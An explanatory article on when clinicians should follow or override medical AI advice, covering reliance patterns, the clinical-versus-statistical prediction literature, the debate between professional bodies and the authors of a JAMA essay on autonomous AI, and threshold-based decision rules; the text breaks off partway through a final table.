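# When clinicians should defer to AI advice and when they should override it

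## What it means to defer to AI advice or to override it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read scans, estimate risks and suggest diagnoses, and its output sometimes conflicts with the judgment of the clinician in charge. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) opens with a case in which a physician judges a patient's CT scan normal, but an AI system detects an abnormality in the same images. Someone has to decide which reading will guide the patient's care.

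AI advice is a diagnosis, risk score or recommended action that a system gives a clinician about one patient. Here it is the finding of an abnormality. The physician's first judgment is what she concluded before seeing the advice. She defers if she follows the advice against her own judgment or in place of it, and she overrides the advice if she decides against it. A deferral rule is a stated policy for when the AI's advice prevails in a disagreement and when the clinician's judgment does.

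Machine-learning papers use "defer" in the opposite direction, for systems that hand a case over to a human. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi trace this usage to work by Madras and colleagues on such systems. "Routing" is a clearer name for the arrangement because software assigns each case to the AI, a clinician or both.

A clinician may accept a diagnosis but disagree with an AI system about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that recommends treatment for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Their patient is 75, has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease, and has one small clot in a minor branch. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The physician agrees with the diagnosis but prefers to monitor the patient closely without blood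 thinners. Untreated embolism can be fatal, blood thinners can cause major bleeding, and clinical guidelines give no definitive answer for a clot this small in a patient this likely to bleed. No later test will show straightforwardly whether the physician or the system was right.

### Decision support and measures of accuracy

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about particular patients. Simpler systems use hand-written rules. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's other prescriptions and recorded allergies, and shows an alert if a rule matches. The doctor can read the rule and judge whether it applies to the patient. Developers train image classifiers on large sets of labelled scans to find statistical patterns that separate diseased from healthy tissue, but nobody can read those patterns as a rule. Risk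 models apply similar methods to medical records, for instance to estimate a patient's chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Large language models take a written description of a case and return possible diagnoses or a plan in prose.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) contrasts older instruments such as the laboratory analyser, which supplies a number for the clinician to interpret, with AI systems, which supply an interpretation that enters the clinician's deliberation directly. A few systems work without a clinician's reading. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, one program screened for retinal disease with no specialist checking the images, so there was no initial human judgment for its result to conflict with.

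Four terms help describe how good a judgment is, whether a person or a machine makes it. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader or test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader or test correctly clears. Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the disease. Calibration, which applies to probabilities, is how closely the confidence stated for a set of judgments matches the share of them that prove right.

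The MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading, provides real values for the first two. Sánchez reports a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without, and a specificity of 98.5 per cent in both arms. The AI-supported figures describe screening with the software in use, not the software alone. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 80 have breast cancer, close to the rate in the trial. At the AI-supported values, screening finds about 64 of the 80 cancers and misses 16. It also raises a false alarm for about 149 of the 9,920 women without cancer. Only 30 per cent of the 213 women told that something looks suspicious therefore have cancer.

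That last figure depends heavily on prevalence. If 800 of the 10,000 women had cancer, as might happen in a clinic for women who have found a lump, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 644 correct findings and 138 false alarms, so 82 per cent of the suspicious results would be cancers. A clinician deciding how much weight to give an AI's positive finding therefore has to consider how common cancer is among similar patients. Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, can hide the problem. Someone who declared all 10,000 women in the first group healthy would be right 99.2 per cent of the time but would find no cancers.

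Suppose a model gives each of 50 patients a 20 per cent risk of sepsis. If 10 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated at that level; if only 3 do, it overstates the risk. A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell patients apart. A program that gave everyone the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless at the bedside. The usual measure of this ability is the area under the curve, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in clinical use that found 0.63.

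### Eight possible outcomes

Access to an accurate AI does not automatically make clinicians accurate. Sánchez reports a randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, scored 76 per cent and physicians without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is old, but the gap between its score and its users' score comes from how people treat advice, and a newer model would not close it just by scoring higher.

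To locate that loss, an evaluator needs three records for each patient: the first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision. The evaluator compares all three with the reference standard, which is the test, follow-up or expert verdict that counts as the true diagnosis. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. Campagner and colleagues call these combinations reliance patterns and identify the bias most likely to encourage each one.

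| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | What the clinician did | Bias that Campagner and colleagues attach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept to a shared error | automation complacency |
| wrong | wrong | right | abandoned a shared error | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| wrong | right | wrong | **overrode right advice** | self-anchoring bias |
| wrong | right | right | deferred to right advice | algorithm appreciation |
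| right | wrong | wrong | **deferred to wrong advice** | automation bias |
| right | wrong | right | overrode wrong advice | algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | wrong | abandoned a shared right answer | extreme algorithmic aversion |
| right | right | right | kept to a shared right answer | confirmation bias (in later cases) |

For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a tumour?", the clinician and the AI disagree only in the four middle rows, and whenever they disagree, one of them must be right. When there are several candidate diagnoses, they can disagree and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues think the debate has neglected this possibility, which a table that allows only two answers cannot show.

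In two of the middle rows, a disagreement leads to an avoidable error. In one, the physician correctly reads the CT scan as normal, changes her mind when she sees the AI's finding, and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. This is automation bias, which means following wrong automated advice when one's own judgment or the available evidence was right. The term also covers a physician who accepts wrong advice without forming her own view, even though the scan plainly contradicts it. A study can place her in the table only if it makes her commit to a judgment before seeing the advice.

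In the other, the scan does contain a tumour, the AI detects it, and the physician dismisses the finding. She displays algorithm aversion if she does this despite knowing that the AI is the more accurate reader. Campagner and colleagues instead put that label beside the row in which the clinician rightly overrides wrong advice. The two placements conflict less than they seem to, because aversion is a disposition that affects decisions across many patients, including some for whom the AI is right and some for whom it is wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the AI alone is right about 15 and the physician alone about 10. If she never changes her mind, she avoids 10 of the AI's errors but makes 15 that following its advice would have prevented. If she always defers, she avoids those 15 errors but makes the other 10.

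A single case therefore proves little about anyone's judgment, because a physician who follows the more accurate source will sometimes be wrong and one who refuses to will sometimes be right. To do better than either policy, she would have to tell the 10 patients from the 15 beforehand. Whether she can depends on how far her errors and the AI's fall on different patients, and on whether anything she can observe at the bedside distinguishes the two groups.

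### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists faced this choice long before medical AI existed. The earliest comparison of expert and formula-based prediction that Grove and Meehl knew of, described in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), is a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois by the sociologist Burgess. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, favoured each man, and compared the count with the opinions of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count covered all of them.

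The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a person combined the information in their head, and statistical if a fixed formula or table combined it. The formula did at least as well in essentially every study, often against clinicians who had more information. In Sarbin's study, college counsellors predicted students' grades from test scores, questionnaires and a personal interview. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. In Wittman's study, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for about 81 per cent and the psychiatric staff for about 45 per cent. But many of the scale's items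 were impressions that a psychiatrist had to form by examining the patient, so the staff's weakness was in combining what they had observed. This limits what the old studies can show about an image classifier, which also does part of the observing.

Meehl also described the standard exception to following a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but knowing about one is close to decisive. In a broken-leg case, the clinician knows a decisive fact that the algorithm does not use. For example, if an AI marks a dense object on a chest scan as suspicious, but the physician knows that a surgeon put an implant there last month, she should override the AI.

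Campagner and colleagues formalize the idea, requiring only that the clinician sometimes detect a disease the algorithm misses and sometimes clear a patient it wrongly flags. This condition is much weaker than Meehl's. A clinician who guessed at random would meet it, since some guesses would be right where the algorithm was wrong. In Meehl's example, the clinician can justify the override by naming a specific fact that a colleague can check.

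Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence again in *Science* in 1989. They still favored statistical methods and kept the broken-leg exception, but they warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, and so worsen the formula's conclusions more often than they improve them. The exception is sound in principle but easy to overuse, because nearly every patient has some feature that the formula leaves out.

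The largest of these reviews covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. When Grove and Meehl reported its first results, they counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. They found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were roughly level. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and professional training made little difference. In the full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis.

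Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel, but the 8 studies in which clinicians did better had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. The second explanation gives some support to overriding a formula in broken-leg cases, where the clinician knows something relevant that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl also thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because it is generally cheaper. That argument is weaker in medicine, because a hospital saves little if a physician has to examine the patient anyway.

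Many practitioners replied that the controversy was needless because they used both methods. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective article on Meehl's work, counts his answer to such objections among his main contributions. Grove and Meehl grant that a researcher can draw ideas from both statistics and clinical experience, but in practice someone has to turn a set of facts about one person into one prediction. If the formula's prediction contradicts the clinician's, using both does not settle which one to follow. Their studies do not settle it either, because they compare clinicians alone with formulas alone. The accuracy of physicians who see an AI's advice and may reject it needs to be tested separately.

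### What a deferral rule requires

The physician with the CT scan first needs to establish whether she or the AI is more likely to be right. A published accuracy figure for the AI is not enough, because she may read scans better or worse than the clinicians in that study, and her patients may differ from theirs. It also matters which of them calls the scan abnormal. Burgess's psychiatrists were competitive at predicting success but poor at predicting failure, and a physician may likewise be reliable when she calls a scan abnormal but much less so when she calls it normal.

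The clinician also needs to know when the general answer fails. An implant that the software has no record of is a good reason to override its advice. A feeling that this patient is unusual is a weaker reason, unless such feelings have proved right before.

The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake could do. If the physician wrongly defers to the AI's finding, the patient may have a needless biopsy, but if she wrongly overrides it, a tumour may grow for another year. If the second harm is much worse, she may have good reason to investigate even when she is probably right that the scan is normal. The balance is different for the patient with the small clot in the lung, because following the advice risks a major bleed and rejecting it risks a fatal embolism.

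## Choosing who decides by default

A deferral rule starts with a default, which determines whether the physician's or the AI's judgment prevails when nothing about the patient gives a reason to trust one over the other. A physician has such a reason if she knows about an implant that is missing from the software's data. More often, the AI marks a shadow on a scan where the physician sees normal tissue, and she knows of nothing missing from the data.

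Medical associations, researchers and investors have proposed several defaults. They disagree partly about what a physician's role should be, and partly about how well clinicians actually decide when they see AI advice and are free to reject it.

### The clinician decides and the AI assists

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI serves as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA explained its reasons that August in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It expects technology to change many of the tasks physicians do today, but it wants physicians to keep weighing evidence against uncertainty, competing risks and the patient's preferences, and to be responsible for the result. For the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, the choice between blood thinners and close monitoring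 depends partly on whether the patient fears a major bleed more than an untreated clot, which a scan cannot show.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose members practise internal medicine, already held this view. ACP (2024) recommended that AI play only a supportive role in clinical decisions, and that physicians remain able to make them without it if the software becomes unavailable. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the college's ethics paper of August 2026 adds that an AI cannot be accountable to patients or appreciate what an individual patient values over time. The paper also cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their own care.

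The argument from accountability supports keeping a physician in charge, but it does not show how often she should override the AI when they disagree. A physician who almost always follows the AI and one who almost never does can both claim to be exercising their judgment. A hospital could also hold a physician responsible for every decision and still tell her to follow the AI's advice unless she can state a reason not to.

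Some clinicians appeal to intuition to defend a wide freedom to override. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), the consultant Jolene Ackerson recalls working as a physician assistant in a neurological intensive care unit. More than once, scans and coma scores indicated that a patient was unchanged, but something seemed wrong to her. She acted on the feeling, and she believes the outcome would have been different if she had deferred to the data. The feeling proved right in all her examples. To judge how far to trust it, she would also need to count the stable patients who gave her the same feeling and the patients who got worse when she felt nothing.

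### The AI decides alone once it is better

An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, takes the opposite position. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow; Neal Khosla, a health-technology executive; and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist. They predict that by 2030 superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows. They limit the claim to five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone.

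They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks, and that once an AI is consistently better than a physician, letting the physician overrule it will make the results worse. If so, the human check that most people regard as a safeguard would harm patients.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies comparing AI with physicians. In one, physicians judged 159 simulated consultations, some conducted by other physicians and some by Google's conversational system AMIE. The judges rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the physicians. In another, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. In a third, on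 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do in practice.

One of their examples is a 2023 randomized trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose clinicians adjusted it in the usual way. The trial is good evidence that software can handle a repetitive adjustment towards a known target, but it shows little about much less constrained tasks, such as working out why a patient is short of breath.

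Emanuel and his co-authors argue that adding a physician would make matters worse, partly because of algorithm aversion. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also expect physicians to lose skill as they rely more on AI. They cite chess as a precedent, where programs first beat the best players and by 2017 were also beating the best teams of people and programs. But chess differs from medicine because a chess program has complete information about the position, while a physician sometimes knows something about a patient that the AI cannot detect.

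Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Yet even Curai, which treats patients online with AI, still keeps physicians for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents physicians, whose work is at stake. These interests are a reason to check both sides' evidence closely.

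John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid, he has also criticized the studies because many were simulations rather than blinded experiments and some did not support the thesis. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that his forecast concerned the next four years. This is a fair defence of a forecast, but a hospital choosing a default has to base its choice on the systems it can install today.

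Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the argument. He agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that physicians may then hinder it. But he thinks such comparisons leave out much of what physicians do, such as breaking bad news. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because residents also valued them for taking in parcels and listening to complaints. In a response that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that keeping a doorman causes no deaths, whereas US physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. Physicians therefore have a lot of room for improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those errors an AI working alone would avoid or how many new ones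 it would make.

The two sides also dispute whether an AI can gather the facts itself. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which language models diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the problem than when the models received a prepared clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were passing on somebody else's case, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad headache. They argue that a person who had that headache would have described it properly. Some would, but real patients also play down their symptoms or forget to mention a drug. Neither the study nor the objection shows how well an AI would question real patients.

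### Dividing the work so that disagreements are rare

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed in 2025 that hospitals separate the roles of radiologists and AI. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves." When both judge the same image, the radiologist may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Radiologists have to decide whether to trust the AI less often if the two have different jobs.

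They describe three ways to divide the work. In an AI-first sequence, software does preparatory work, such as summarizing the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In a doctor-first sequence, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and software drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Under case allocation, software sorts the images into those the AI handles alone, those a radiologist handles alone and those both work on. One department could use different arrangements at different times. A trauma centre might have an AI go through chest X-rays first overnight and switch to the doctor-first sequence when teaching trainees.

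The sequences reduce conflict because the radiologist and the software answer different questions, but the software can still influence her reading. If its summary of the record omits a previous cancer, she reads the scan with the wrong expectations and sees no advice that she could reject.

Case allocation goes further, because it removes the second opinion for some patients. Suppose an AI clears 6,000 of 10,000 chest X-rays as normal, but 12 of those 6,000 show abnormalities. No radiologist looks at those 12 images, so nobody catches the errors. Patients may still be better off if radiologists reading all 10,000 would have missed more than 12 such abnormalities, or if they use the time they save to read the harder images better. Either way, the hospital has decided to defer to the AI on 6,000 patients, and it needs the same evidence as for any other decision to defer.

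Rajpurkar and Topol presented the scheme in an editorial, not a trial. They call for pilot programmes in real departments to measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

### A default that depends on accuracy and errors

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, writing in *NEJM AI* in 2026, base the default on how accurate the clinician and the AI are relative to each other and how much their errors differ. In a simplified version, either the clinician or the AI is more accurate, and they make mistakes either mostly on the same patients or mostly on different ones, which gives four zones.

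The table gives an invented example of each. Every row has 100 patients and a yes-or-no diagnosis. The more accurate of the two is wrong about 10 patients and the less accurate about 20.

| More accurate alone | Their errors fall on | Both wrong | They disagree about | Errors if the more accurate one always prevails | Errors if every disagreement ends correctly | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
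| AI | mostly the same patients | 9 | 12 | 10 | 9 | follow the advice except in a broken-leg case |
| AI | mostly different patients | 2 | 26 | 10 | 2 | follow the advice unless she can identify what the AI has got wrong |
| clinician | mostly the same patients | 9 | 12 | 10 | 9 | keep to her first judgment, since the advice adds little |
| clinician | mostly different patients | 2 | 26 | 10 | 2 | decide herself, but look again whenever the AI disagrees |

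If the errors fall mostly on the same patients, combining the two judgments can't do much better than using the more accurate one alone. Even a referee who always chose correctly between them would prevent only one error per 100 patients, so the argument for letting one party decide is strongest in this case. If the errors fall mostly on different patients, such a referee would prevent 8 of the 10 errors. But a real clinician has to recognize when she is right and the AI is wrong, and when the AI is the more accurate, that is true in only 8 of the 26 disagreements.

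A clinician who cannot recognize them does damage. If she settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, she makes 15 errors in every row, halfway between the better and the worse of the two. When the AI is more accurate, she does better with its advice than without it (15 errors rather than 20) but worse than the AI alone (10 errors). This pattern would appear even if clinicians used the advice with no skill, so it doesn't require stubbornness or a general dislike of algorithms.

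The zone depends on the task and the group of patients, not on the hospital or profession. A radiologist may be better than the software at reading scans taken after surgery and worse at finding small nodules in the lung. A new version of the software can move a task from one zone to another. So each of the other defaults may be right for some tasks. The table compares only accuracy, so it leaves out accountability, which is the AMA's reason for keeping physicians in charge. It also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are usually worse than others.

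### What happens when clinicians use AI advice

The broadest comparison is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone that pooled the results of 106 experiments measuring people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Medical Economics reports that adding the AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but that when the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own.

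A clinician who is more accurate than the AI would lose accuracy by tossing a coin to decide whether to follow its advice. The people in those experiments who were more accurate than the AI gained from its advice, so they must have accepted good advice more often than bad. One likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting wrong answers to it. At least 20 of the 106 experiments concerned medicine, but the others did not, and all of them appeared before the middle of 2023. They are useful for showing how people treat advice but are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

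Another review, published in 2025, found across 52 clinical studies that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two did best separately. Emanuel and his co-authors cite this in support of their view, but it doesn't show that the teams did worse than the AI. If the two perform equally well, a hospital may reasonably keep the clinician for accountability or because patients prefer it, but it then has to justify the cost on grounds other than accuracy.

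Results from trials with language models vary a good deal, and the same model can help physicians with one kind of decision and hardly at all with another. In the GPT-4 trial where physicians gained almost nothing from the model and scored 16 points below it, Goh and colleagues had fifty physicians diagnose up to six written cases in an hour. The same group later ran a trial of management, meaning decisions about tests and treatment after or alongside the diagnosis. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases drawn from real patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources and did not differ significantly from the model alone.

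The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes another diagnostic trial. Clinicians with conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. Those with AI averaged 85 per cent if they saw its opinion before forming their own, and 82 per cent if they saw it afterwards. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The cases and scoring differed from those in Goh's trials, so we cannot tell from the scores why the gap was smaller than the 16 points in Goh's first trial. But the results do show that involving a physician does not always lead to a gap that large.

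Physicians may also contribute information that a team fails to use. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), summarized in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues collected five language models' answers to more than 2,000 written cases. They used a statistical method to combine these with 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had submitted for the same cases. The combined answers were the most accurate. Adding the physicians' lists could not have helped if the physicians had known nothing that the models did not. Nobody had to weigh the two opinions in their head, the step at which Meehl's clinicians had failed.

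Emanuel and Baker-Butler consider a study by Zeltzer and colleagues the best answer to the complaint that AI beats physicians only on prepared cases. In 461 real visits, an AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This is stronger evidence than results on written cases, because the AI had to collect the facts itself. But the result counts against human oversight only to the extent that the physicians read the AI's recommendations and rejected them, since a physician who never opened the recommendation was working alone.

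### Whether these results justify removing the clinician

A team that always followed the AI would score the same as the AI. When a team does worse, its members must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Removing the clinician would prevent this, but a hospital could instead restrict overriding, for example by requiring her to follow the advice unless she can name a decisive fact that the AI did not have. Most of the studies let clinicians accept or reject advice as they saw fit, so their results are evidence against unrestricted overriding, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl also warned about in 1989. These studies did not test whether busy clinicians would keep to a restriction.

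Most of them also used written or simulated cases. In a written case, the clinician and the AI read the same text, so the clinician cannot know about an implant that the text leaves out. This removes the best reason for overriding, and broken-leg cases are therefore almost absent from the evidence. The case writer has also done part of the work by deciding which facts to include. Simulated patients test more than written cases do, but an actor still has only the history in the script.

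Inexperience with the AI may also have lowered the teams' scores. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants had never used the advanced systems before. With practice, they might learn when the advice is reliable, but they might just as easily learn to accept it without checking it.

None of this shows that keeping a clinician in the loop is safe. A hospital that relies on her to catch the AI's mistakes assumes that she can recognize them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. If she rejects good advice as often as bad, her review lowers accuracy while appearing to be a safeguard. Emanuel and his co-authors are right that "AI-assisted" does not mean "safer", and anyone who defends keeping the clinician on grounds of accuracy needs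 evidence that she improves the results.

But an AI that does better than physicians on average may still fail badly on some patients. The four authors concede that language models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, in which researchers try to provoke errors. They also acknowledge recent studies in which physicians alone did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing cases with atypical features and paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. An average over hundreds of cases can hide such exceptions. If the hospital removes clinicians from every case, it also removes them from the cases in which they are more accurate than the AI.

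Most of the scores measure how well someone performed a step in care, not whether the patient recovered. Ranji recalls in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that hospitals have spent decades improving such steps without always improving outcomes. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure. Clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial is not evidence against autonomous AI in particular. It does show that better paperwork or reasoning, whether by clinicians or AI, does not guarantee healthier patients.

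For now, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the *JAMA* essay's. Clinicians should not be free to override an AI on a hunch when it is clearly more accurate than they are. Excluding them altogether would require evidence that they cannot recognize even the exceptional cases in which they should override it, and studies with hardly any such cases cannot provide that evidence.

### What a hospital should measure first

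Before choosing a default, a hospital needs to know how accurate its clinicians are on their own, how accurate the AI is on its own, and how accurate the clinicians are when they use the AI. It can measure all three on the same patients if it records the clinician's first judgment, the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision for each one. The AI should work from the scan or record as it stands at the time of the decision, because a test on records that a researcher has tidied won't measure the AI's accuracy in routine use.

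A comparison of clinicians and the AI should cover the patients for whom the hospital plans to use the system, including the easy cases. A set of difficult cases from a journal would exaggerate how often the clinicians and the AI disagree, and could make either look better than it is in ordinary work. The clinicians should be the ones who will use the advice, working under their usual time pressure.

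Suppose a hospital does this for 500 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer. The clinicians alone are right about 420, the AI alone about 440 and the clinicians with the AI about 430. Someone who compared only the clinicians' results with and without the AI would call the system a success, since accuracy rose from 84 to 86 per cent. But the AI alone reached 88 per cent, so someone who compared only that with the combined result might want to remove the clinicians.

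The individual records are more informative than the totals. Suppose the AI and the clinicians were both right about 390 patients, both wrong about 30, and disagreed about the other 80. The AI was right in 50 of those disagreements and the clinicians in 30. If the clinicians never changed an answer on which both agreed, 40 of their 430 correct final decisions came from the disagreements, the same number that tossing a coin would be expected to get right. Always following the AI would have got 50 right. This hospital should therefore follow the AI by default, at least until someone can say what distinguishes the 30 patients about whom only the clinicians were right.

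## Writing the rule: accuracy, shared errors and the cost of mistakes

A default settles whose opinion usually prevails, but it treats all disagreements alike. To decide a single disagreement, a clinician needs to know the probability of disease given both her own opinion and the AI's. She also needs an action threshold, the probability above which acting is better, on average, than not acting.

### The action threshold

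The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the threshold approach in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) reviews how it works. The net harm of a miss is the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated, minus the harm the same patient would have suffered with treatment. The net harm of a false alarm is the harm of treating a healthy patient, minus any harm of leaving that patient untreated.

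Let p be the probability of disease. A clinician who acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the cost is then that of a false alarm. If she does not act, she is wrong with probability p, and the cost is that of a miss. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm),

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1 per cent, and she should often act even though the patient is probably healthy. The formula also applies to disagreements about treatment. For the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, p would be the chance that the clot does serious harm without blood thinners.

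Clinicians can rarely put figures on these harms, so Nixon and colleagues use the formula in reverse. They divide the probability of no disease by the probability of disease to find how many times worse a miss must be than needless treatment to justify acting. At a 20 per cent probability of disease, a miss must be four times worse. In one of their cases, a 40-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a routine test finds bacteria in her urine. She has no urinary symptoms and about a 6 per cent chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be about 16 times worse than treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues think it would not be, so they recommend waiting, and they can reach that conclusion without quantifying the harm of antibiotic resistance.

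Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) later added the option of ordering a test. The clinician then has two thresholds. She withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

The basic formula assumes that the probability of disease and the costs are independent, and *The threshold model revisited* also covers the case where they are not. Suppose the cancers that an AI detects and a radiologist misses tend to be small and slow-growing. Missing one would do less harm than missing an average cancer, so the threshold for those patients should be higher.

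### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so it misses 10 sick patients and raises 90 false alarms. The clinician has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, so she misses 20 sick patients and raises 45 false alarms. Suppose also that their errors are independent given disease status, so the AI is equally likely to miss a sick patient, or to raise a false alarm about a healthy one, whether or not the clinician makes the same error.

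The AI detects 18 (90 per cent) of the 20 sick patients the clinician misses. It also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the 855 healthy patients she clears, or 85.5 on average. So 18 of the 103.5 patients only the AI suspects have the disease, or 17.4 per cent. By the same reasoning, 8 of the 48.5 patients only the clinician suspects have it, or 16.5 per cent. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the AI and the clinician miss the same patients.

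| Who suspects the disease | Healthy | Sick, independent errors | Share sick | Sick, shared misses | Share sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4.5 | 72 | 94.1% | 80 | 94.7% |
| only the AI | 85.5 | 18 | **17.4%** | 10 | **10.5%** |
| only the clinician | 40.5 | 8 | **16.5%** | 0 | **0%** |
| neither | 769.5 | 2 | 0.3% | 10 | 1.3% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the clinician should call every patient in the two disputed groups healthy. She then acts only when she and the AI both suspect the disease. This rule results in 32.5 errors, about half as many as the clinician makes alone.

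If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the threshold for acting is 9.1 per cent. The chance of disease is above that in both groups of patients on whom the clinician and the AI disagree, so she should now act whenever either she or the AI suspects the disease. She will raise 130.5 false alarms but miss only 2 sick patients.

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost if a miss counts as ten | The same, with shared misses |
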